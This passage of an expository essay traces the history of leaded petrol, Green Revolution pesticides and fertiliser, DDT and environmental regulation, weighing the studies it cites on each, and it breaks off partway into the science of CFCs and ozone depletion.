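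The first serious challenge to Kehoe came from outside medicine. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the air, the water, his clothes and his hair kept contaminating his samples. After developing strict methods to keep it out, he realised that earlier researchers had mistaken contamination for the natural level. In 1965 he published an estimate that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere held 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper, recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job, but Arctic ice and deep-sea sediments later confirmed that lead had risen sharply since the industrial revolution.

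His result undermined Kehoe's argument because finding a lead level in everybody doesn't show that the level is safe if everybody is contaminated. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* puts pre-industrial blood lead at about 0.016 micrograms per decilitre. American children under six averaged 16.5 in the mid-1970s, about a thousand times as much.

However, Patterson had measured exposure, not illness. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first proposed health-based limits on lead in petrol in February 1972, few published studies supported them, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. EPA officials argued that the law allowed prudent measures without irrefutable evidence of harm.

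Better evidence came from children's teeth. Blood mainly reflects recent exposure, whereas a milk tooth stores lead over years. For *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979), the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues collected teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren. They compared 58 children who had high lead in their dentine, the hard tissue under the enamel, with 100 who had low lead. The high-lead group did significantly worse on an IQ test and on measures of speech processing and attention. None of 39 other variables explained the differences. The study was still observational, and because it compared only the two ends of the range of lead levels, it could not show how the harm grew with the dose.

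In 1982 a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and an EPA advisory council eventually dismissed the charge. The National Institutes of Health opened another inquiry in 1991, after a law firm that represented Ethyl suggested it. Kovarik, who sides with Needleman, writes that this inquiry vindicated his methods and conclusions.

Later studies are better evidence than either side's account of the dispute. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear et al., 2005) combined seven studies that had followed 1,333 children from birth or infancy. It estimated the following losses after adjusting for other influences.

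| Rise in blood lead (micrograms per decilitre) | IQ points lost | Points lost per microgram |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 | 0.51 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

More than half the loss occurs below 10 micrograms, a sixth of Kehoe's threshold for children. Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, disputed the analysis, which had included her own data, arguing that it controlled poorly for family circumstances such as the quality of the home. Poor families tend to have both more lead and lower scores, so incomplete adjustment exaggerates the effect. *Intelligence gain and social cost savings attributable to environmental lead exposure* cites a later statistical re-evaluation that found the conclusions robust. But no reanalysis can fully correct for something the original studies measured badly, so the true loss could be somewhat smaller.

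### How the United States removed the lead

By 1970 American petrol contained about 960 grams of lead a year for every person in the country, as Cerling, Fernandez and Smith (2026) calculate in *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*. The first big move away from leaded petrol was made to protect catalytic converters and had little to do with lead's effect on children. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required deep cuts in other exhaust gases, and car makers met the requirement by fitting these converters, but lead ruins their platinum surfaces. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed unleaded fuel. New cars used it from the 1975 model year, and the EPA required filling stations to sell it.

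The EPA also limited the lead that each refinery could use. Ethyl sued, and a panel of judges threw out the limits in 1974. The full appeals court restored them in 1976, holding that the law was precautionary and did not require proof of actual harm. After several delays the limits took effect in October 1979.

The first limits applied to the average lead content of all of a refinery's petrol, leaded and unleaded. Under a limit of 0.5 grams a gallon, a refinery that made half its petrol unleaded could put 1 gram in each leaded gallon, and one that made three-quarters unleaded could put in 2 grams. This encouraged refiners to make unleaded petrol but not to take lead out of the rest. In 1982 the agency changed the limit to 1.1 grams per *leaded* gallon. It then lowered the limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 grams in January 1986.

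The EPA based the last cut on a cost-benefit analysis. Newell and Rogers give its estimates for 1986, in 1983 dollars.

| Effect of the 0.1-gram limit | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Children's treatment and remedial teaching | About 600 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Vehicle maintenance | About 900 |
| Fuel economy | About 200 |
| Adults' blood pressure and its consequences | Over 5,000 |
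| **Cost, mainly to refiners** | **608** |

Even without the blood-pressure estimate, the benefits came to about three times the cost. The figure for children was probably too low, because it covered only medical care and extra teaching for those above 25 micrograms per decilitre. It excluded the value of IQ lost by children below that level.

Of the three kinds of failure described at the start, leaded petrol was mainly a harm that fell on others, and concealment prolonged it. The measure was sound, since lead did raise octane and make engines run better. The companies profited while other people's children bore much of the damage. The companies also denied that alternatives existed and played down the known danger to workers, while their own laboratory dominated the research that a regulator would have needed. They could not have concealed the effect of low doses on IQ before the 1970s,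 because nobody had measured it. Motorists also bore some of the cost without noticing. Removing the lead saved more on maintenance and fuel alone than it cost, but leaded petrol sold for about 7 cents a gallon less, and few drivers would have connected a rusty silencer with the fuel.

The phase-down was also the first large environmental programme to use tradable permits. From late 1982, refineries that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell their unused rights to those that used more. Suppose the limit is 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol. One refinery makes 100 million gallons with 0.9 grams in each, so it is 20 million grams under its limit. Another, with older equipment, makes 50 million gallons with 1.5 grams in each, so it is 20 million grams over. If the second buys the first one's unused rights, their combined average is 1.1 grams and the limit is met. At the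 usual early price of under a cent a gram, those rights would cost less than $200,000. From 1985 refiners could also save rights for later use, and they saved 10.6 billion grams' worth.

Trading also solved a political problem. The Reagan administration had considered relaxing the limits, partly to help small refineries struggling to meet them. *Leading the Charge* explains that the public opposed this, and that refiners who had already bought new equipment wanted their competitors to face the same rules. Letting small refineries buy rights to use lead made a strict limit acceptable.

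By mid-1987 refiners were trading more than half of all lead rights. Newell and Rogers put the savings from trading and banking at hundreds of millions of dollars, though the EPA kept no full record of prices. But because the limit was an amount per gallon, service stations found they could add alcohol to leaded petrol, lower its lead content and sell the rights they gained. By early 1986 about 600 of these blenders were filing reports, more than twice the number of ordinary refineries, and their many errors slowed enforcement. The scheme worked partly because cars spread the lead across the country, so each refinery's location hardly mattered. Trading would be riskier for a pollutant that stays near its source.

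The limits on lead in petrol account for about 36 per cent of the fall in petrol lead between 1979 and 1988. Most of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with ones that had catalytic converters, which would have happened anyway, but later.

### The end of leaded petrol elsewhere

Other countries repeated the American experience, often decades later. Shanghai began its phase-out in 1997. According to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*, the share of the city's children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from 57.8 to 25.7 per cent within a year. China banned leaded petrol nationwide in 2000.

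In 1996 the World Bank called for a global phase-out and estimated the benefits at more than ten times the cost. Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government World Bank urges lead phaseout* gives the cost as about 2 US cents a litre. In 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and its partners began a campaign against leaded petrol, 117 countries still used it. The partnership gave technical help, dealt with resistance from oil dealers and lead producers, and invested in refinery upgrades. Sub-Saharan Africa had switched by 2006. Algeria was the last country to switch. Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* reports that Algeria's national oil company had planned to keep selling leaded petrol until the end of 2021 but ran out in July.

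UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) cites an estimate that the bans prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. UNEP was celebrating its own campaign when it published this figure, and nobody can count such deaths directly. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

### Estimates of the damage

The best-known estimate of the harm in the United States comes from McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. They calculated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 had lost the most, an average of 5.9 points. More than 170 million people had had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre in early childhood.

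The researchers took blood lead measurements for 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016 from a national health survey. No comparable data exist for 1940 to 1975, so they estimated children's blood lead in those years from petrol sales, using the relation between leaded petrol use and children's blood lead in 1976–93. They then sorted everyone into seven bands of exposure and assigned each band a loss based on the curve from Lanphear and colleagues.

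So nobody measured blood lead nationally in the generation with the largest estimated loss. Blood lead closely tracked petrol use in the years that the researchers could check, but the relation may have been different earlier, when less lead had built up in city soil. Any error in the IQ curve, including the one that Ernhart suspected, would also affect the estimate. Other errors probably make the estimate too low, because petrol sales do not show which children received very high doses from lead paint or old pipes.

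The total includes the effects of lead from every source, because a blood test doesn't separate them. *Childhood Lead-Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At-Risk Housing Nationwide* (2026) nevertheless presents it as a figure for petrol alone. McFarland and colleagues treat petrol as the main source from the 1940s to the late 1980s, so petrol probably caused most of the loss.

In February 2026, Cerling and colleagues published lead measurements that reach back before 1976. They analysed 47 hair samples from people in the Salt Lake City area, some of whom had kept locks of hair from childhood. Lead averaged 60.5 parts per million in the 1960s, 49.7 in the 1970s, 14.9 in the 1980s and 0.5 in 2020–24. The area also had two large lead smelters, and smelting there ended in 1972. The steepest fall came after that, while refiners were removing lead from petrol, so the removal probably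 caused much of the fall. The study has fewer than 11 samples for each decade before 2020, too few to estimate how much.

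## Pesticides and fertiliser in the drive for farm yields, 1940s to the 2020s

After the Second World War, farmers in rich countries raised their yields with new seed, factory-made nitrogen fertiliser and synthetic pesticides. From the 1960s, farmers in much of Asia and Latin America did the same. The benefits were much larger than those of leaded petrol. The damage also differed in that some of it fell on the farmers who did the spraying.

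### What the new methods achieved

Older rice varieties were tall, and extra nitrogen made their heads of grain so heavy that the stalks fell over. Breeders at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines crossed a tall variety with a semi-dwarf one from Taiwan, and in 1966 they released IR8, which stayed upright. *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia* (Thorburn, 2015) gives IR8's best trial yield as 10.13 tonnes a hectare. The spread of such varieties, first of rice and wheat and later of other crops, became known as the Green Revolution.

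Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, estimated what the new seed contributed in 90 developing countries. Breeders released improved varieties of different crops at different dates, so the economists could compare crops that had them with crops that did not yet. They found that the varieties raised food-crop yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010, not counting the gains from farmers switching to the improved crops. Combining these results with each country's earlier mix of crops, they estimated that a ten-year delay in the new varieties would have lowered output per person in 2010 by 17 per cent. The delay would also have added 223 million people, because birth rates would have stayed higher, so the fear that extra food would simply lead to more people was mistaken.

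The yield estimate is more reliable than the income estimate, because many of the countries that gained most from new rice and wheat were in Asia, where incomes may also have grown quickly for other reasons. Gollin was also serving on a panel of the research network that developed many of the varieties when he and his colleagues wrote early drafts of the paper.

Fertiliser and pesticides contributed too. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimated that synthetic nitrogen fed about 48 per cent of the world's population. *Crop losses to pests* (Oerke, 2006) calculated that without protection, weeds, insects and diseases would destroy about half of the potential wheat harvest and over 80 per cent of the cotton. With protection, losses were under 30 per cent for both.

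Higher yields also saved land, though less than their advocates claimed. Norman Borlaug, the wheat breeder who won the 1970 Nobel Peace Prize, argued that at 1950 yields the world would have needed more than a billion extra hectares to grow its grain. Stevenson, Villoria and colleagues (2013), in *Green Revolution research saved an estimated 18 to 27 million hectares*, used a model of the world economy in which prices respond. They estimated that without the improved varieties, cropland in 2004 would have been only 17.9 to 26.7 million hectares larger, with about 2 million hectares of additional deforestation, because food would have cost more, people would have bought less of it, and farmers would have farmed existing fields more intensively. The two estimates are not fully comparable, because Borlaug counted every cause of higher yields and Stevenson and colleagues counted only better seed.

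The saving is global, but particular forests may still be cleared. Purdue University's *New study assesses impact of agricultural research investments on biodiversity, land use* (2025) notes that better technology made farming more profitable in parts of Africa and Latin America, which encouraged farmers there to clear land.

### How spraying multiplied a rice pest

Insecticide did less for tropical rice yields than seed or fertiliser. *Management strategies for key insect pests of rice* (Heong and Sogawa) cites economists who doubted that insecticide paid for itself. Insecticide also turned the brown planthopper, a sap-sucking insect about 3 millimetres long, from a minor pest into a major one. Two standard books on Asian rice pests from the 1960s did not include a picture of it. In 1977 it destroyed over a million tonnes of Indonesian rice, enough to feed more than 2.5 million people, according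 to *How Rice Farmers Clean Up the Environment, Conserve Biodiversity, Raise More Food* (Kenmore, 1991). Kenmore ran the rice pest programme of the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and was defending its work, but field measurements support his explanation that insecticide made the planthopper a major pest.

In an unsprayed paddy, predators build up before the planthoppers arrive, because they can feed on other insects early in the season. A small bug feeds on the planthoppers' eggs, water striders eat the hatchlings, and spiders eat the older insects. Kenmore reports that these predators could suppress an influx of more than 1,000 breeding adults per square metre with no loss of rice.

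An insecticide kills the predators but misses many of the pest's eggs, which are laid inside the plant. The young hatch into a field with few predators, and more than ten times as many survive. A generation takes only 22 days, so the effect compounds within one crop. A tenfold increase in survival produces 100 times as many insects after two generations and 1,000 times as many after three. Kenmore estimates that the increase in real fields is hundreds of times.

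Spraying also speeds up evolution. Breeders had responded to the first outbreaks with rice that planthoppers found distasteful, such as IR26. A few planthoppers could still feed on it, and without predators their offspring multiplied quickly. Within three seasons, planthoppers in most of East and Central Java could eat IR26. Insecticides likewise favour insects that can survive them, and farmers who see more planthoppers spray again.

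Surveys alone could not show whether spraying caused planthopper outbreaks. In one Thai province, farmers who sprayed more often harvested less, but they may have sprayed more because their fields were already infested. A 1991 comparison of treatments in farmers' fields in Vietnam's Mekong Delta is better evidence. The sprayed field lost its predators and had a serious outbreak. Extra fertiliser makes rice more nourishing for planthoppers, and an unsprayed field that received it at first had a surge of eggs, but predators ate them.

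### Indonesia's ban and its aftermath

The Indonesian government required farmers who bought seed on credit to take pesticide with it, advised them to spray on a fixed schedule, and paid 85 per cent of the cost of insecticide. Average rice yields rose from 2 to 4.5 tonnes a hectare during the 1970s and 1980s. By 1984 Indonesia, once the world's largest rice importer, was self-sufficient in rice. Officials were held accountable for tonnes of rice and packages of supplies, and they neglected the predators that nobody counted, as the multitask model would predict.

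In 1985–86 planthoppers destroyed an estimated 275,000 hectares of rice. Officials at each level understated the damage to avoid embarrassing their superiors. According to a story Thorburn heard from supporters of the later reforms, President Suharto learned the truth only because farmers from his home village appealed to his brother. Scientists then brought matchboxes of insects and spiders to his office to explain what was happening.

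In November 1986 Suharto banned 57 insecticide products from use on rice, and the government removed the subsidy over the next two years. By about 1990, rice output had risen by more than 12 per cent while pesticide production had fallen by more than half. A summary from the Convention on Biological Diversity puts the increase at three million tonnes over four years. The ban may not have caused the increase, since farmers also planted newly resistant varieties, but harvests still grew despite a large cut in insecticide. Thailand, Vietnam and Malaysia, which had no such ban, suffered large planthopper outbreaks around 1990.

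The government's first attempt to teach farmers the new approach failed. It used the same system of lectures and leaflets that had promoted spraying, and it had reached less than a tenth of the intended 10,300 farmers when the money ran out after seven months. From 1989 an FAO-supported programme used field schools instead. In each school, about 25 farmers met every week for a season to count the insects in a paddy, and they often compared a sprayed plot with one they managed themselves. Graduates cut their spraying from an average of 2.8 times a season to less than once, and their yields were slightly higher.

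More than a million farmers had attended a field school by 1999, when the programme ended. The reform had lost its main protector when Suharto resigned the year before. The agriculture ministry then loosened its controls on pesticides, and the value of pesticide imports rose from $50 million in 2000 to nearly $300 million in 2012. Companies offered dealers bonuses and held lotteries for farmers, with prizes that included trips to Mecca. Severe outbreaks returned in 2009, and Thorburn thinks losses in some areas matched or exceeded those of 1985–86. He warns that official statistics are poor, and his account relies heavily on interviews with people who had worked for the programme. Only about 2 per cent of the country's rice farmers and farm workers had ever attended a field school, so most had no such training when the controls weakened.

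### DDT and *Silent Spring*

DDT had already shown the dangers of heavy spraying. The Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered in 1939 that it killed insects, and Allied armies used it against typhus and malaria. It was cheap, a single application worked for months, and it rarely poisoned people outright. But DDT breaks down slowly and dissolves in fat, so it builds up in animals' bodies.

DDT builds up in animals' bodies, a process called bioaccumulation, because they clear it slowly. Suppose an animal eats a share *f* of its own weight each day, in food containing DDT at concentration *c*. It absorbs a share *a* of that DDT and gets rid of a share *k* of its stored DDT each day. The concentration in its body rises until losses equal intake, at *afc*/*k*. With *f* = 0.02, *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.001 (invented values), it settles at 16 times the concentration in the food. After three such steps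 up a food chain, the top predator carries about 4,100 times the original concentration. If an animal cleared a tenth of its stored DDT each day, the concentration in its body would settle at less than a fifth of that in its food. In a Long Island salt marsh, Woodwell, Wurster and Isaacson (1967) found 0.04 parts per million of DDT residues in plankton and 75 in a gull, nearly 1,900 times as much.

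The American marine biologist Rachel Carson brought the problem to a wide public in *Silent Spring* (1962). One of her examples was Clear Lake in California, where the authorities had used DDD, a close relative of DDT, to kill gnats, diluting it to about one part in 50 million of water. Grebes, which eat the lake's fish, died in large numbers, and their fat contained 1,600 parts per million of DDD. Chemical companies attacked the book, but in 1963 President Kennedy's science advisers supported much of her case. The best evidence on birds came after Carson died in 1964, when researchers showed that DDE, a breakdown product of DDT, thinned eggshells so much that they cracked in the nest.

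William Ruckelshaus, head of the EPA, banned nearly all remaining uses of DDT in June 1972. He overruled the examiner who had heard seven months of testimony and recommended keeping the main uses. American use of DDT had already fallen from about 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 12 million, partly because insects had become resistant. The number of known bald eagle pairs in the 48 contiguous states rose from 417 in 1963 to 9,789 by 2007. Protecting the birds from hunters and preserving their nesting sites also contributed to the recovery.

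Carson wrote, "It is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used," but some critics hold her responsible for millions of malaria deaths. They often cite Sri Lanka, where spraying helped cut cases from about 2.8 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963, before they rose again to more than half a million in 1969. Sri Lanka had stopped routine spraying years before the American ban, because malaria had almost disappeared. The ban also did not apply abroad and exempted public health uses. When the government resumed spraying, resistance, which Carson had warned about, eventually forced it to switch insecticides.

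The critics have a better case in South Africa. The country stopped using DDT against malaria in 1996, and mosquitoes resistant to the replacement insecticide returned. Annual cases rose from fewer than 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000, then fell after the country brought DDT back and introduced better drugs. The 2001 Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants accordingly allows DDT for disease control. Spraying the inside walls of houses uses far less DDT than spraying cotton fields and exposes far fewer insects, so resistance should spread more slowly. A ban on farm use can therefore help keep DDT effective against malaria.

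### Nitrogen that misses the crop

Much of the fertiliser applied to fields never reaches the harvest. *50 year trends in nitrogen use efficiency of world cropping systems* (Lassaletta et al., 2014) estimates that harvested crops contain 47 per cent of the nitrogen that reaches the world's cropland, down from 68 per cent in the early 1960s. *Managing nitrogen for sustainable development* (Zhang et al., 2015) puts the share in 2010 at about 25 per cent in China and 68 per cent in the United States and Canada.

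Some of the rest escapes into the air as ammonia, which falls on land and water elsewhere. Rain washes out nitrate, which soil holds only weakly. Bacteria turn some of the nitrate into harmless nitrogen gas and a little into nitrous oxide, which over a century warms the climate about 270 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

The last kilograms of nitrogen that a farmer applies cause a disproportionate share of the nitrogen loss. In this invented example, applying *N* kilograms of nitrogen per hectare gives a yield of 5 + 0.05*N* − 0.000125*N*² tonnes per hectare. Grain contains 12 kilograms of nitrogen per tonne and sells for $200 per tonne, and fertiliser costs $1 per kilogram.

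| Nitrogen applied (kg) | Yield (tonnes) | Nitrogen left over (kg) | Revenue minus fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 9.20 | 10 | $1,720 |
| 160 | 9.80 | 42 | $1,800 |
| 180 | 9.95 | 61 | $1,810 |
| 200 | 10.00 | 80 | $1,800 |

A farmer would apply 200 kilograms for the highest yield but 180 for the most profit. Cutting back from 180 to 160 costs the farmer only $10 a hectare and reduces the leftover nitrogen by 30 per cent. But the benefit goes to people downstream, and in an uncertain season a little extra fertiliser is an inexpensive way to guard against a poor yield.

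The Mississippi drains much of the American Midwest into the Gulf of Mexico, where the nitrogen and phosphorus it carries feed algae each summer. When the algae die and sink, bacteria use up oxygen decomposing them. The river water is lighter than the salt water, so it lies on top and keeps fresh oxygen from mixing down. Fish leave if they can, but many slower animals on the seabed die.

Researchers measured this dead zone at 4,402 square miles (about 11,400 square kilometres) in July 2025, compared with 6,705 the year before and a record 8,776 in 2017. Its size varies widely with river flow and storms, so the five-year average, 4,755 square miles, is a better guide. Federal and state agencies aim to reduce that average to 1,900 by 2035, after missing an earlier deadline of 2015. They rely mainly on voluntary measures by farmers.

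Denmark regulated manure from the 1980s and later set a compulsory nitrogen quota for each farm. *Policies for agricultural nitrogen management* (Dalgaard et al., 2014) reports that the nitrogen surplus on farmland fell from about 170 kilograms a hectare to below 100 over 30 years, while farm output held up. Farmers complained that the quotas lowered the protein in their wheat, and the government relaxed the quotas in 2016.

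### Two studies of lost predators

Fields of Indonesian rice showed what predators were worth to farmers. Two recent studies tried to measure what their loss cost in human lives.

In *The economic impacts of ecosystem disruptions* (2024), the economist Eyal Frank studied the effects of a fungal disease that has killed bats across North America since 2006. Bats eat crop pests, so he expected farmers to spray more insecticide where bats died. He compared counties before and after the disease arrived with counties it had not reached. In the affected counties, insecticide use rose by 31.1 per cent and infant mortality by 7.9 per cent, which amounts to 1,334 additional infant deaths. Crop revenue fell by nearly 29 per cent even though the area of farmland did not change, which Frank takes as a sign that insecticides were a poor substitute for bats and that crop quality declined.

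Marx-Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues (2025), in *Bats, bugs, and babies*, reject the claim that insecticides caused the infant deaths. Several of them work on pesticide safety at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment. They object that Frank linked the bat disease to insecticide use and to infant deaths, but never directly tested the link between insecticides and deaths. His two results would be enough if the disease could affect infants only through insecticides, but his study suggests another route, because a 29 per cent fall in crop revenue could harm the health of poor families. According to EPIC, an institute at Frank's university, he controlled for economic conditions, but county averages may miss hardship within farming households.

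Their statistical objections are more serious. In most single years the estimated effect on mortality was too uncertain to rule out zero, and it was statistically significant only when Frank grouped the years in pairs. The effect also shrank between the fourth and fifth years after the disease arrived, while insecticide use kept rising. Outsiders need permission to use the infant death records, which makes the result harder to check. The increase in insecticide use is therefore more credible than the estimated number of deaths.

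China's Four Pests campaign of 1958 set out to exterminate rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows. Officials mobilised people to kill sparrows because they ate grain, although scientists warned that the birds also ate insects. In 1960 the government replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list. By then China was in the famine of 1959–61, in which tens of millions of people died.

In *Campaigning for Extinction* (2025), Frank and four co-authors tested whether killing the sparrows had made the famine worse. China had no good count of its sparrows, so they used an ecological model to estimate how well each county's habitat suited the birds, and compared harvests before and after the campaign. For each standard deviation increase in suitability (a typical difference between counties), the fall in yields was 5.3 per cent larger for rice and 8.7 per cent larger for wheat. The state kept requisitioning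 grain, and mortality was 9.6 per cent higher in the counties that suited sparrows best. They attribute nearly a fifth of the national fall in crop output, and nearly two million deaths, to the loss of the birds.

That estimate depends on how well the study separated the effects of the sparrow campaign from those of the rest of the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's drive for rapid growth. In the same years, officials forced farmers into communes, sent many of them to make steel and exaggerated harvests, which led the state to take too much grain. If those policies were harsher in areas that suited sparrows, which often suited grain too, the estimate would count some of the policies' harm as an effect of losing the sparrows. Even if the estimate is correct, most of the famine deaths had other causes.

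## How environmental law and the ozone treaty limited industrial damage, 1969 to the present

The American bans on DDT and leaded petrol each removed one product after decades of use. From 1969 legislators also wrote general rules that could cover any project or pollutant, some of which applied before damage occurred. In 1987 governments went further and agreed to limit a family of chemicals while scientists were still debating their effects.

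### Environmental impact statements

The US Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in December 1969. Under the act, a federal agency must write a detailed statement of the likely effects and the alternatives before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam or licensing a pipeline. Agencies usually start with a shorter assessment, and if they find no significant impact, they can go ahead. Otherwise, the agency publishes a draft statement, takes comments, publishes a final version with its replies, and records its decision.

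The Act does not require an agency to choose the least harmful option. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the Act prohibits only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency may therefore drain a wetland if it first discloses that it will. The Act has force because opponents can sue, and a judge can stop a project until the agency has studied what it left out. This helps uncover damage that nobody has looked for, but it does not change who pays for that damage.

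Critics say environmental review delays useful projects. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that environmental impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average, with a median of 3.5. Some of the delayed projects would have cut pollution. Bennon and Wilson (2023) studied large energy and transport projects from the same period and found that opponents had sued over nearly two-thirds of the solar projects.

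Defenders of the law reply that few projects need a full environmental impact statement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that statements covered less than 1 per cent of reviewed actions, while about 95 per cent fell into exempt categories. Some of the delay also comes from funding, design changes and other permits. The benefits are harder to count than the delays, since no agency keeps a list of projects dropped because their effects would have looked bad in a statement.

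Critics of environmental review have been winning. In 2023 Congress limited environmental impact statements to two years and, in most cases, 150 pages. The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide regulations on reviews in 2025. In May of that year the Supreme Court ruled on a railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. It told judges to defer to agencies and held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, such as the extra drilling that a new railway might encourage.

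### Standards that existing technology could not meet

Regulators often base a limit on what the best existing equipment can do. This discourages companies from developing anything better, because demonstrating it could bring a stricter limit. A technology-forcing standard instead sets a limit that no current product can meet, with a deadline and a penalty. The first company to meet it can keep selling while its rivals cannot.

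The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and 90 per cent less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Manufacturers faced a fine of up to $10,000 for each car that failed, but the threat was weak because no government would close the whole car industry if every company failed together. American companies said the deadlines were impossible to meet. Honda weakened that claim by building an engine that met the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter.

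The EPA and Congress still postponed the deadlines several times. Manufacturers met the original hydrocarbon limit in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, but did not meet the nitrogen oxide limit until the mid-1990s. The law failed by its original timetable, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975, only five years after Congress acted.

The EPA estimated in 1997 that the Act had produced benefits worth $22.2 trillion between 1970 and 1990, at a cost of about $0.5 trillion. Its estimates of the benefits ranged from $5.6 trillion to $49.4 trillion, so even the lowest was about ten times the cost. A second study, in 2011, put the benefits of the Act's 1990 amendments at $2 trillion for the year 2020 alone and the costs at $65 billion. Most of the benefit came from fewer early deaths caused by fine particles.

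These are an agency's estimates of its own programme, and they assume that without the Act pollution would have grown with the economy. Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, through local laws and cleaner fuels. The estimates also cover the Act as a whole, so they cannot show that each rule was worth its cost.

Economists have tested parts of the estimate by comparing counties that exceeded the national limits, and so had to impose stricter rules on factories, with similar counties just under the limits. Isen, Rossin-Slater and Walker (2017) found that children born in the stricter counties just after the 1970 rules took effect earned about 1 per cent more at around age 30. Greenstone (2002) found that the same counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries over 15 years relative to the others, although some of those jobs may only have moved. Walker (2013)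 estimated that after the 1990 amendments the average worker in a newly regulated industry lost the equivalent of 20 per cent of a year's earlier pay. The benefits probably still far exceed the costs after these corrections, but the costs fell on particular people, such as laid-off steelworkers.

Later tailpipe standards reduced smog further in the early 2000s. Silva (2026) reports in *Wildfires Are Reversing Years of US Air Quality Gains, Study Finds* that longer and more intense fire seasons have since erased much of that progress, and that vehicle standards cannot control wildfire smoke.

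### The precautionary principle and the repeal of the endangerment finding

West German officials developed the precautionary principle in the 1970s to control air pollution. The best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This form is weak because it rules out one excuse for delay without specifying how much to do. A stronger form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to sell the product, the reverse of the Kehoe rule for leaded petrol. The European Union's chemicals law of 2006 comes close to this by requiring companies to supply safety data before they can sell a substance.

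The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because precautions carry risks too. South Africa, for example, had a malaria epidemic after it stopped using DDT. This objection does not apply to the weak form, and Sunstein accepts a version of the principle for catastrophic risks.

American law adopted a precautionary test in the 1970s. After the appeals court upheld the limits on lead in petrol without requiring proof of actual harm, Congress wrote this test into the Clean Air Act in 1977. WHQR's *EPA's Zeldin says the agency ‘not authorized’ to regulate greenhouse gases* (2026) quotes the wording for vehicles, which covers air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under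 the Act. Two years later the EPA found that six greenhouse gases endanger the public. This "endangerment finding" provided the basis for limits on emissions from vehicles.

On 12 February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding and the greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. Its 2025 proposal had drawn on a report by five climate contrarians. Nilsen (2026) reported in *Trump repeals EPA’s ability to regulate climate pollution* that by the time of the repeal, the agency relied far more on the legal argument that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority over climate change. Roll Call's *EPA repeals endangerment finding, tailpipe emissions standards* (2026) reports claimed savings of $1.3 trillion in total and $2,400 per new vehicle. Calculating the net savings would require subtracting the cost of the extra fuel that less efficient cars burn and of the damage from their emissions.

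More than a dozen environmental and health groups sued within days of the repeal. A lawyer at one environmental organisation expected the case to take a few years (Nilsen, 2026, *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate*). If the Supreme Court sides with the administration, only Congress could restore the EPA's authority. The main oil industry group had not campaigned for the repeal, because a patchwork of state laws and lawsuits could replace the federal rules. In June, other plaintiffs challenged the procedure the EPA had used (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). By August, a Supreme Court case may have been slowing the administration's next climate rollback (Chemnick, 2026, *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*).

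### CFCs and the ozone hole

Thomas Midgley, who had found the lead additive for General Motors, also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928. Refrigerators of the time used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household when they leaked. CFCs hardly reacted with anything and were neither flammable nor very toxic. Midgley demonstrated the last two properties in 1930 by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it. He had been wrong about the safety of lead, but he was right that CFCs posed little direct danger to people nearby. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, spray cans and foam.

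In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gas went. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks it down, so it drifts up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. The chlorine (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃), the gas that shields the ground from most of that light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

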